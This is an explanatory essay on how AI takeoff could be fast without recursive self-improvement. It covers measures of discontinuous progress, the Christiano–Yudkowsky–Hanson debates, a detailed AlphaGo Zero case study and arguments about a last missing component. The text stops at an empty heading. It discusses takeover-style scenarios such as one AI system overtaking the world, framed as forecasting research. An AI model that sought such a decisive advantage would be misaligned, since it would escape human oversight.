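# Fast AI takeoff without recursive self-improvement: design breakthroughs, scaling, spare hardware and market competition

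## What counts as a fast takeoff without self-improvement

In a fast AI takeoff, artificial intelligence goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in months or less, or before weaker AI has transformed the economy. The starting point is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Most accounts of a fast takeoff rely on recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. But a takeoff could also be fast for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. For example, people might find a much better design, or the first AGI might be able to run immediately on a very large number of existing computers.

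There is no settled threshold for "fast". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called takeoffs of minutes to days "fast", months or years "moderate", and decades or centuries "slow". AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, considers this in line with common usage. A six-month takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale but fast by the looser definition above.

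Much of the interest in fast takeoff comes from the possibility of a sudden jump. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* connects large jumps with one party gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, with a single deployment that matters more than all the others, and with sudden surprises in general.

### Breaks, steep trends and short times

"Fast" progress can mean several things, which can occur separately. One is a discontinuity, or jump, which is a single advance well above what earlier progress would have led people to expect. A discontinuity need not bring AGI close, since a chess program can leap years ahead of its predecessors and still only play chess.

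Progress can also be fast without a sudden jump. If an ability doubles every three months, it grows sixteenfold in a year, yet anyone who had plotted the last few doublings could have predicted the next one. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away. The post discusses a forecast of this kind by the researcher Tom Davidson. He expected about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

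A takeoff may last only a few months even at an ordinary rate of progress, if the two levels of ability it spans are close together.

The distinction has practical consequences. After a break in the trend, forecasts from past data fail. When the change takes little calendar time, governments and companies have little time to react, even if they saw it coming. On a steep trend, a small lead becomes a large advantage. If a quantity doubles every three months, a developer six months ahead of its rival has four times as much of it.

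An acceleration is easy to confuse with a jump. Progress can speed up without a jump, in which a single model lands far above the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

### Christiano's output test

The most widely used test for a slow takeoff measures world output rather than AI ability. In *Takeoff speeds*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) contrasted a breakthrough within a small group (fast) with a continuous acceleration spread across the economy (slow). By his test, a takeoff is slow if there is a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

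Output that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, and output that doubles in one year grows 100%. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years. In a slow takeoff, the world therefore goes through a period of growth far faster than anything it experiences today before growth becomes explosive. In a fast takeoff, it skips that period. The test is therefore directly relevant to whether weaker AI transforms the economy first.

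Christiano's test is a less reliable guide to what happens in the technology. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into an AI-driven part and the rest, and points out that a small AI sector can grow smoothly for years before it noticeably affects total output. In an invented example, suppose the AI sector starts at 0.1% of output and grows fivefold every year, while the rest grows 3%. Total output then rises by about 3%, 5%, 12% and 44% in the first four years and by about 145% in the fifth. The first one-year doubling begins during the fourth year, when output is still less than 50% above its starting level. No four-year doubling has come before it, so this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, although the AI sector grew at the same rate throughout.

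Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for sudden takeoffs since the 2000s, had a more basic objection. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he expected world output to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly, partly because regulation and bureaucracy keep useful inventions from spreading. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval takes most of the time. On this view, the lack of an economic boom is weak evidence about how close AI is to a dangerous threshold. The test can also mislead in the other direction, since a real jump in ability may reach the economy so gradually that output rises smoothly.

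The labels have also caused confusion. In Christiano's "slow" takeoff, AI has large effects earlier relative to superintelligence, and superintelligence itself may arrive sooner. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that people will predictably take "slow" to mean longer timelines, and recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Yudkowsky also thought the framing unfair, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect large effects to be further from the present.

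### Measuring a jump in years

To test claims about discontinuities against history, one needs a way to say how big a jump was. AI Impacts sizes jumps in years of earlier progress. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers take the gain since the last data point, work out how many years the earlier trend would have needed to produce it, and subtract the years that actually passed:

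size of jump = (gain since last point ÷ earlier gain per year) − years elapsed

In an example from AI Impacts, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a field that stalls for a century and then makes up all the expected progress at once shows no jump.

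The size of the jump depends on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. AI Impacts normally assumes either a straight line or exponential growth, and leans towards exponential growth when the data are ambiguous. If the 600 units had instead been growing exponentially by a third of a percent a year, which is also two units at that level, the same development would be a jump of about 81 years. When progress seems to have sped up, AI Impacts waits for a third point before starting a new trend. It also judges separately whether each jump is a clear departure from an established trend, since it is not surprising for a point to miss a line drawn through sparse, noisy data.

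Computer chess shows how this works on real data. The Swedish Chess Computer Association played programs against one another and rated them in Elo, a scale on which the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning. The top rating on its list rose from 1631 in 1984 to 2935 at the end of 2007, or about 57 points a year. By the end of 2008 it was 3238. That one-year gain of 303 points equals about 5.3 years of progress at the earlier rate.

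AI Impacts first described this jump as a discontinuity in 2007 worth a bit over five years of progress. Its later write-up, *Historic trends in chess AI*, reports a four-year discontinuity in 2008. The sizes seem to differ because the later figure subtracts the one year that passed from the 5.3 years of progress, leaving 4.3. Both figures are well below the group's ten-year threshold, and the jump drew attention only because progress had otherwise been so regular.

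Some of the gain came from better hardware rather than better chess programs. The association moved some programs to a faster computer with more memory at about the time a new leader, Deep Rybka 3, joined the list. The average program gained around 120 points at that moment, and the jump on the Swedish list was larger than on other rating lists by roughly the same amount. Without those 120 points, the gain is 183 points, or a little over three years of progress in one year, and the jump shrinks to about two years.

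### The choice of scale

Elo ratings suit chess because winning games is most of what people mean by being good at chess. The same is true of Go, which helps explain why AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, became a popular test case in this debate. General ability, however, has no natural unit, and the same advance can be a jump on one scale and steady progress on another.

This can happen even in chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. A yes-or-no measure of whether a computer can beat the champion went from no to yes that year. The leading rating on the Swedish list, which covered programs on standard hardware, rose by 81 points, not far above its average rise. The 2008 jump didn't change the yes-or-no measure, because computers could already beat the champion.

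AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, distort progress more systematically. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many of them into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark that links a model's ECI to its expected result. The curve is flat near 0% and 100%, so models of very different ability get similar results there. If AI ability rose by the same amount every year, the yearly results on such a benchmark could be 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Someone who saw only these results would wrongly report near-stagnation, then a surge, then a slowdown. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* criticises the practice of plotting scores over time and looking for speed-ups.

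Logarithmic scales raise a similar problem. A quantity that doubles every year makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, while on an ordinary scale each year adds as much as all the earlier years combined. Both plots are correct, and a reader can't tell from them which one shows "real" ability.

For takeoff, the most important gap is between test scores and usefulness. In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021), Martin and Eth imagine a future language model that goes from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on a language test when its developers use ten times as much computing power. That gain may be exactly on trend, but it would be a huge economic jump if the smaller model could plan a day ahead and do little more than write news articles, while the larger one could plan a year ahead and run a company. Martin and Eth admit that the evidence about sudden gains comes from tests such as next-word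 prediction, and that direct evidence on how usefulness grows with computing power might not appear until AI is much closer to AGI.

According to AI Impacts, nuclear weapons were a jump in explosive power per unit of mass but not obviously in cost-effectiveness. A claim that AI has jumped or will jump therefore means little unless it specifies a measure, preferably one that people were already trying to improve.

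### Jumps to human level and jumps beyond it

Martin and Eth built their model to map disagreements about advanced AI, and it distinguishes two possible jumps. AI could jump from well below the human level to that level, which they call "high-level machine intelligence" (close to AGI). Or it could reach the human level on schedule and then jump far beyond it. The first jump would leave people without experience of systems slightly weaker than AGI. With the second, they would have that experience but might not have time to use it.

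There are four main routes by which either jump could happen without self-improvement:

- **A simpler and better design.** If few fundamental breakthroughs remain, a single one could cover much of the distance to AGI, or overshoot it.
- **A last missing component.** A system may yield little of its value until its final part is in place, as an emulation of a human brain presumably would if it were 99% complete.
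- **Larger training runs.** Ability could rise much more steeply with training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, than smaller runs had suggested.
- **Spare hardware.** If the world already has far more computing hardware than the first AGI needs to run, its owners could quickly copy it many times or speed it up.

The first three mainly concern the climb to AGI. Spare hardware mainly concerns what happens just after.

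### Four positions

In Martin and Eth's model, successful recursive self-improvement produces an intelligence explosion, in which AGI speeds up advances in AI hardware or software so much that progress becomes almost vertical over a large range. AI Impacts notes that a feedback loop would not strictly be a jump, or discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last, though it could look much the same from the outside. An explosion could also begin some time after AGI, following slower growth.

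Martin and Eth summarise the public views of Yudkowsky, Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson and an unnamed sceptic on each question separately, as follows.

| | Intelligence explosion? | Jump around AGI without self-improvement? | Growth of the economy once AGI matures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | Ever faster, with no significant doublings on the way |
| Christiano | Yes | No | Ever faster, with complete doublings of about a year on the way |
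| Hanson | No | No | Doubles every few weeks or months |
| Sceptic | No | No | Doubles every few years or more slowly |

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect an intelligence explosion but disagree about whether a jump comes before it. Hanson and the sceptic agree with each other on both questions but expect very different worlds, because steady growth can be extremely fast. None of the four expects a jump without an explosion. That combination is coherent, and Martin and Eth's model allows for it, but it has had no prominent advocate, so the arguments for jumps mostly come from people who also expect self-improvement.

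The table also overstates how firm the positions are. The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Hanson's view belongs to a somewhat different debate, since he expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains.

### Where the boundary blurs

AI already takes part in AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. Some observers take this as a sign that full automation of the research is coming, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools. Either way, a feedback loop already exists, however weak, so "without self-improvement" can only mean that the loop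 does not account for most of the gain.

The measure in years gives a rough way to judge that. If AI tools make research 20% faster, and progress speeds up in proportion, a year brings 1.2 years' worth of progress at the old rate. To jump five years ahead of the old trend in one year, research would need to run six times as fast. So if a large jump occurs when tools have sped up research only modestly, most of the jump must have had another cause, such as a new design or a much larger training run.

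The distinction between takeoff with and without self-improvement is harder to maintain after AGI arrives, because AGI can by definition do AI research. A developer with a lot of spare hardware could run many copies of the AGI and immediately assign many of them to that research. A takeoff that began with a better design or idle computers would then continue as recursive self-improvement, perhaps within weeks.

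## AlphaGo Zero: a large gain from a simpler design

The best-known case of a better design bringing a large gain is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that Google's AI company DeepMind presented in 2017. In October 2015, DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo had become the first to beat a professional player on the full board without a handicap. AlphaGo Zero had fewer parts, learned nothing from human games and was far stronger. Eliezer Yudkowsky saw this as evidence that AI can advance extremely fast without improving itself. How well the case supports him depends on what produced the gain and how quickly Go programs were improving anyway.

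### The original AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. The strongest programs before AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search and reached strong amateur level. They looked further ahead along promising moves than along poor ones, and they judged a position by playing many fast, partly random games from there (called playouts or rollouts) and counting the wins.

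AlphaGo kept this search and used neural networks to guide it. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how they built it:

1. They trained a policy network, which gives a probability to every legal move, to predict the moves of human players. It learned from 30 million positions on an online Go server, and then predicted 57% of moves correctly in positions it had not seen. The best result from other research groups was 44.4%.
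2. They let a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted it to make winning moves likelier. The new network beat the original in more than 80% of games.
3. They trained a value network to predict who would win from a given position. It learned from another 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play.
4. They combined the networks with tree search.

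The search ran many simulated lines of play from the current position. At each step it followed the move with the highest total of two numbers, the move's average result so far and a bonus:

bonus ∝ policy network's probability for the move ÷ (1 + number of earlier visits)

The bonus directed the search towards moves that the policy network rated highly but the search had rarely tried. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged two scores for it, one from the value network and one from a fast playout to the end of the game. After the simulations, it played the move the search had visited most.

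Human games and playouts both helped this version. It averaged the value network's score with the playout results, and won at least 95% of games against variants that used only one of the two. The policy network that imitated people also guided the search better than the stronger network trained by self-play, presumably because people consider a wider range of good moves.

AlphaGo running on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. A version running on many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. In March 2016 an improved AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

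### What AlphaGo Zero removed and what it kept

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, a 2017 *Nature* paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero and describes several simplifications. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and the rules of the game, and used no human games. Its only input was the stones on the board over the last few turns and whose move it was, whereas earlier versions also received hand-designed features. A single network replaced the separate policy and value networks, with one output for the move probabilities and another for the likely winner. AlphaGo Zero evaluated positions with this network alone, without playouts.

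This was a residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. This design makes it practical to train much deeper networks than the plain kind used in the original AlphaGo.

Many people believe that AlphaGo Zero also did away with search. It did not. The mistake is easy to make, because random playouts gave Monte Carlo tree search its name and AlphaGo Zero had none. But the tree search stayed, and DeepMind gave it a bigger role by using it in training as well as in play. Training repeated this loop:

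1. The best network so far played 25,000 games against itself. It ran 1,600 search simulations for every move, which took about 0.4 seconds.
2. Each search produced new move probabilities, based on how often it had visited each move. These were usually much better than the network's first guess, because the search had looked ahead.
3. Training adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to those of the search, and its predicted winner closer to the actual winner.
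4. After every 1,000 training steps, the updated network played 400 games against the best one so far, and took its place if it won more than 55% of them.

Leaving out a small term that discourages extreme weights, the error that training reduced for each position was

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the result of the game (+1 or −1), v is the network's prediction of it, and the sum runs over all moves, with π the search's probability for a move and p the network's. The squared term shrinks as the network gets better at predicting winners. The rest shrinks as its move probabilities approach those of the search. In effect, the network learned to produce at a glance what had taken 1,600 simulations, and the better network then made the next search stronger.

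Search also mattered after training. AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 when it always played the move to which its network gave the highest probability. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of games, and this gap was 2,130 points. Without search, AlphaGo Zero would have been slightly weaker than the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

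Silver and colleagues rated the four versions of AlphaGo in a tournament with five seconds per move:

| Version | Best-known result | Human games in training? | Hardware in play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui 5–0, October 2015 | Yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, March 2016 | Yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017 | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
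| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

GPUs are graphics chips, which also suit neural networks, and TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks.

DeepMind trained two versions of AlphaGo Zero, which accounts often confuse. The smaller version trained for three days on 4.9 million games of self-play. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and then beat it 100–0. The larger version, shown in the table, had a network twice as deep and trained for 40 days on 29 million games.

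### How much came from design and how much from compute

DeepMind tested how much the network's design contributed by training four versions on the same two million games of self-play, covering each combination of separate or merged policy and value networks and plain or residual layers. It then gave all four AlphaGo Zero's search and had the resulting players compete. Residual layers added over 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks added around 600 more, partly because one network takes less computation to run than two, but mainly because learning both tasks together gave the network a more broadly useful representation of the board.

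Those 1,200 points look like most of the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero, but the figures are not strictly comparable because games between close relatives of one program tend to exaggerate differences in strength. Researchers had developed residual layers for image recognition, and DeepMind adopted them when they were the state of the art in that field, so the gain from them did not come from a discovery about Go.

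A rough comparison with AlphaGo Master suggests that AlphaGo Zero gained fairly little strength by giving up human knowledge. Master had the same kind of network, learning method and search as Zero, but it began by learning from human games and kept the playouts and the handcrafted features. It was 1,119 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee and only 327 weaker than Zero, so more than three-quarters of the improvement from Lee to Zero came without giving up human knowledge.

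The case for design looks strongest in the hardware needed to play. AlphaGo Zero ran on a single machine with 4 TPUs, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. In *AlphaGo Zero*, a post on DeepMind's website, Silver and Hassabis (2017) credit the change in algorithm with making the system "much more powerful and efficient". Their chart shows the chips' power ratings falling from over 40,000 watts for AlphaGo Fan to about 10,000 for AlphaGo Lee, and to a small fraction of that for the last two versions.

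Adjusting the network's weights during training took 64 GPUs and 19 other servers, not counting the machines that played the training games, whose number DeepMind did not state. At roughly 150 moves a game and 0.4 seconds a move, 4.9 million games add up to more than nine years of play. To finish them in three days, DeepMind must have run over a thousand games at once.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that training AlphaGo Zero took about 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012. AlphaGo Zero used about 1,700 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day. The next largest system for which OpenAI shows its calculations, a neural translation system, used 79. Compute in the largest training runs had been growing about tenfold a year since 2012, and AlphaGo Zero was at the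 top of that trend.

Hardware had already made a large difference to the first AlphaGo. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, on the eve of the match with Lee Sedol, that AlphaGo's rating ranged from around 2,200 with one GPU to well over 3,000 with 280. That is the difference between an amateur and a professional. With one GPU, it would have been only slightly stronger than the leading programs of the time, Crazy Stone and Zen.

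The gain cannot be divided cleanly between design and compute, because the design made so much compute useful. The supply of human games is limited, and imitating them can hold a program near the level of the people who played them. Self-play guided by search produces new training games for as long as the machines run, and the games improve along with the network. A laboratory with the same design and a thousandth of the compute would have had a much weaker program, and the older training method might have gained little from the extra compute.

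### Yudkowsky's argument

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, an October 2017 post, Yudkowsky returned to his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. "Foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff in which one AI system overtakes the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero favoured his side for three reasons.

As Yudkowsky remembered it, Hanson had doubted that architecture, the basic design of a system, matters much compared with the knowledge people have accumulated about each field. If Hanson were right, a new AI system couldn't quickly become good at many things, because it would first need all that knowledge. Go players had centuries of it, including standard corner sequences and tactics that experts taught to children. AlphaGo Zero learned without this knowledge and played better than the versions that had used it.

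The premise is true but needs qualifying. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences during training, then came to prefer variations unknown to professionals. It learned ladders, a capturing pattern that beginners learn early, surprisingly late. So a strong player still needed much of what people knew about Go. AlphaGo Zero showed that a program could rediscover that knowledge in days, which damages Hanson's position in any field where the same is possible.

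Yudkowsky also stressed that one laboratory had pulled ahead. He read Hanson as predicting that no single laboratory would get far in front, because adapting AI to a particular field would require many components that different companies would make and sell to everyone. Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero was too simple to need such a market. If nobody else could build it, he wrote, that was because they lacked TPUs, DeepMind's skill in using existing ideas such as residual networks, or both.

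DeepMind was ahead, but its rivals were also improving. Brundage reports that Facebook's Go program had gained two to three amateur grades in the few months before AlphaGo's first victory became public, and that Zen had also improved, reportedly after its developers added neural networks. One or two people worked on the Facebook program, compared with 15 to 20 on AlphaGo. Tree search and residual networks had also come from researchers outside DeepMind, which fits Hanson's picture of shared components better than Yudkowsky's account suggests.

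The last reason was speed, which bears most directly on takeoff without self-improvement. Within about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being so much better than people that DeepMind lost interest in playing them. Yudkowsky had based most of his case for a fast takeoff on AI that improves AI. He argued that something similar had happened here just because people improved and simplified a design. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against such speed.

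One might object that AlphaGo Zero did improve itself, since each network generated the games that trained the next. But this loop improved only its play. People wrote the learning algorithm, chose the network and decided how long to train it, and the program did nothing to speed up AI research. It wasn't recursive self-improvement in the sense that matters for takeoff. It does suggest how fast such a loop could be, and Christiano said in 2021 that if AI improved AI in the way AlphaZero improved at games, a takeoff would be extremely fast. (AlphaZero is the later DeepMind program that learned chess and shogi as well as Go by the same method, though people often use the name for AlphaGo Zero too.)

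### Hanson's replies

Hanson answered that a Go program is narrow. He had never denied that AI can make rapid progress on a particular task, but he doubted that one system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Firms often make a large advance in a single product, and a Go program has about the scope of a typical software product. Before changing his mind, he wanted to see a dataset of software projects in which some kind of AI showed unusually large and general gains.

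Hanson's other reply was that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular jobs. Computers sort lists far better than any person, and linear regression makes superhuman predictions with little more than matrix algebra. Yet people solve most practical problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and managing the complexity is usually the hard part. Hanson thought AlphaGo Zero was one more tool. He saw no reason to think that it was the last one needed, or that whoever found the last one would overtake everybody else. Better evidence would come from how complex broadly capable systems turn out to be, and the human brain, the best existing example, is arguably very complex.

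The reply about narrowness is hard to dispute, and Yudkowsky had written that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI. The reply about complexity is weaker. AlphaGo Zero replaced several specialised parts with one general method and got better as a result, so it was more than another tool in the collection. If the same thing kept happening in broader and broader systems, the complicated combinations Hanson had in mind might prove temporary. A single program for one game couldn't show whether that would happen, so Hanson was right that the case was weak evidence, but he gave it too little weight.

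In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, observed that much of the post also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that OpenAI released within a few years of AlphaGo Zero. They had a simple, standard design and used a great deal of compute, and they beat many specialised programs at those programs' own tasks without further training. Language models handle a much wider range of tasks than a Go program, so they are a more serious problem for Hanson's argument.

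### How far above the trend?

In their 2021 discussion, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how surprising AlphaGo had been. Christiano thought the first victories were close to the trend. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. A stone is a unit of playing strength, which he took to be worth 230 Elo points. In 2012 the best programs were at a good amateur level. About four years later, AlphaGo Fan was four or five stones stronger by DeepMind's ratings, and about one of those stones came from using more hardware during play.

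AlphaGo Zero was harder to fit. Christiano first guessed that it was five or six years ahead of schedule, and then worked it out in the same way that AI Impacts measures jumps. He put it about 3,200 Elo points above the best system of 2012, and the earlier rate of progress at about 200 points a year:

3,200 ÷ 200 − 5 years elapsed = 11 years ahead

He subtracted at least two years to account for the hardware used in play, and noted that ratings from self-play exaggerate gaps between the strongest programs. That suggested seven to nine years, but his overall best guess was about ten, which he agreed was a lot more than five. AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial jump is also ten years.

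By the same arithmetic, AlphaGo Fan was about three years ahead of the trend, AlphaGo Lee about five and AlphaGo Master about nine, before any correction for hardware. DeepMind built up this lead across several versions in two years. The largest step was from Lee to Master, which took ten months and would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen stones as the measure in hindsight because they made events look predictable. He also thought that going from a good amateur to the top professional level in four years was a huge leap. Christiano replied that the graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and that he was using stones only as a unit of Elo. Yudkowsky objected more broadly that people can always explain afterwards why something was on trend, but that nobody in the field had announced a year earlier that Go programs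 were about to beat professionals.

The historical record supports this complaint less than Yudkowsky supposed. Brundage cites a forecast by Hiroshi Yamashita, who extended the trend of Go programs in 2011 and predicted superhuman play in four years; it took five. About a year before AlphaGo's victory became public, the games researcher Michael Bowling told Brundage that superhuman Go was at most five years away. Others, including the designer of Crazy Stone, had expected a longer wait, and Silver and colleagues wrote in 2016 that people had thought the feat at least a decade off. But that statement describes people's opinions, so it doesn't show that AlphaGo was ten years ahead of the trend.

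Misremembering was also a problem. Yudkowsky recalled that forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, but the figure on the public forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus was about 65% just before the match.

Christiano attributed the jump mainly to how few people had worked on Go before. When a field has had little investment, a well-funded newcomer can quickly try many things that nobody else has had the time or money for. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* broadly supports this. It dates large corporate spending on Go to early 2016, or somewhat earlier in private, after decades of work by small teams. Christiano expected similar jumps to be much rarer in economically important technologies, because many people already work on those.

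Yudkowsky thought the amount of earlier work didn't matter. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes him arguing that AlphaGo contained very little innovation compared with all the existing technology it used, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". A sudden rise in ability can follow a long series of small technical steps. Yudkowsky accepted that he couldn't have predicted that Go would be where a trend broke, but he expected some trends to break upwards, and AGI to be one of the places where this happened.

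Chess is a useful comparison because programmers had worked on it much harder than on Go, and the Swedish rating list records steady progress over decades. If a better design is enough to cause a jump, neural networks should have caused one in chess too, but their effect should have been smaller if Go jumped mainly because it had been neglected. Christiano asked Yudkowsky to predict the chess record. Yudkowsky guessed that the curve would jump somewhat at Deep Blue, level off, and jump again with DeepMind's programs. He had no firm opinion, though, and noted that DeepMind had aimed for a general method more than for the strongest possible chess. Christiano didn't know the answer either, because the list then included only an early version of neural evaluation.

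An earlier attempt at neural chess fits Christiano's view. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) reports that Giraffe, a deep-learning chess engine from 2015, had an Elo rating of only 2412, about the level of engines from the late 1990s. The new approach began far behind its well-tuned competitors and needed more work before it could lead. Giraffe is only one engine, written as a student project, so we can't tell from it whether the later programs made a jump.

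### Learning without a perfect simulator

AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, but it did need an exact simulator of Go. Silver and colleagues report that they built in the rules for which moves are legal, what position results from each move, and how a finished game is scored. They also matched the network's structure to the grid of the board and used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value.

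AlphaGo Zero's search used the rules of Go to work out what would follow from each move, and its network learned from final results that the rules always scored correctly. In business, no program can calculate exactly how customers and rivals will respond to a decision, and the outcome may take years to appear and still be disputed. Waiting for real-world results would also slow training. If each of the 4.9 million training games had been an experiment that took a day, a laboratory running a thousand at a time would have needed over 13 years.

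A program can try to learn a simulator from data instead. But a search for the best outcome will also find plans that look good only because the simulator is wrong, so errors that hardly matter for prediction can ruin a plan.

Many problems lie between Go and running a company. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, and programmers can test much of their code automatically, so an AI system can get quick and reliable feedback on both. Silver and Hassabis hoped that similar techniques would help with other structured problems, such as protein folding, saving energy and finding new materials. In fields like these, a better method could bring gains as sudden as those in Go if the feedback is easy to get and measures what people want.

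Yudkowsky expected the objection that Go is a closed system. He replied that people had still needed centuries to learn the game, and that the objection assumes the real world contains a great many facts that even a very fast AI could learn only slowly. He wanted people to state that assumption openly, because the world might end if it were false. This is reasonable, but AlphaGo Zero's results don't test the assumption, since everything there is to know about Go follows from its rules.

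A general method is also different from a general system. DeepMind could apply nearly the same method to chess and shogi, but a network trained on Go could play only Go. In 2016 Brundage described most progress in the field as progress towards general ways of building narrow systems. Such progress need not bring a broadly capable system much closer.

Language models share AlphaGo Zero's simple design and heavy use of compute, as Kokotajlo noted, but they became broad by learning from an enormous amount of human writing. No simulator exists for most of what people do, so accumulated human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero didn't need, became the main training material.

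## A last missing component

Language models hold more knowledge than any person, but many researchers think the models still lack something essential, and that AI could improve abruptly once someone adds it. Two arguments support this expectation, and people often treat them as one. The first is that only a few breakthroughs remain before AGI, so each must be large. The second is that some systems do almost nothing useful until every part is in place, so adding even a small last part can make the whole system useful.

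The two arguments imply different warning signs. If a few large breakthroughs remain, AI should improve in a few large steps, each useful in itself. If one last component is missing, developers could do nearly all the work with few useful results, and the final step might be a minor piece of engineering.

### Few breakthroughs and missing gears

In *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, Martin and Eth first ask whether hardware or software will hold AGI back longest. If it is software, they ask whether the last step will supply "missing gears", components that the rest of the system needs in order to work. The number of remaining breakthroughs matters only if the last step does not supply them.

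Their example of missing gears is whole brain emulation, scanning a brain in detail and simulating it on a computer. A team that had mapped every neuron but misunderstood how the connections between them change might have done 99% of the work and still get only noise from the simulation.

Suppose a system has ten parts, each scored from 0 to 1, and nine of them are perfect. If the system's value is the average of the scores, it is already at least 0.9, and perfecting the tenth part raises it only to 1. If the value is the product of the scores and the tenth part scores only 0.05, the system has 5% of its full value, and perfecting that part makes it twenty times as valuable.

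People can sometimes stand in for a missing component, which makes its eventual arrival less dramatic. AI Impacts gives the example of navigation. Computers could find routes long before they could drive, and human drivers used those routes, so self-driving cars won't suddenly improve navigation. This doesn't work for every ability. A human driver can't use the very fast reactions of a computer that can't drive safely.

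For the few-breakthroughs argument, Martin and Eth assume that the remaining breakthroughs are all about equally large, and distinguish three cases:

| Breakthroughs remaining | New paradigms | Smaller breakthroughs | Last step before AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0–2 | 0–9 | Possibly a large jump |
| Intermediate | 3–9 | 10–100 | A small improvement |
| Huge number | More than 10 | More than 100 | A small improvement |

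They based the intermediate case on AI's history. By their count, AI has had three major paradigms (hand-coded knowledge, deep search and deep learning) and maybe ten times as many decent-sized breakthroughs, such as the Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models.

The numbers are guesses, because Martin and Eth had not settled on a definition of a breakthrough. They also quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who listed four that were still needed: understanding language and common sense, learning cumulatively, discovering hierarchy, and managing one's own mental activity. Each of these might be a series of smaller breakthroughs. Language models have since improved greatly at language and common sense, over several generations.

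A small number of remaining breakthroughs doesn't guarantee a jump. The number could be zero, and if no insight is missing, a jump would have to come from larger training runs or spare hardware. If four equal breakthroughs remain, the last one covers a quarter of the distance from today's AI to AGI, so the more AI can already do, the smaller that jump will be. A breakthrough could still carry AI far past AGI.

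### The one-algorithm argument

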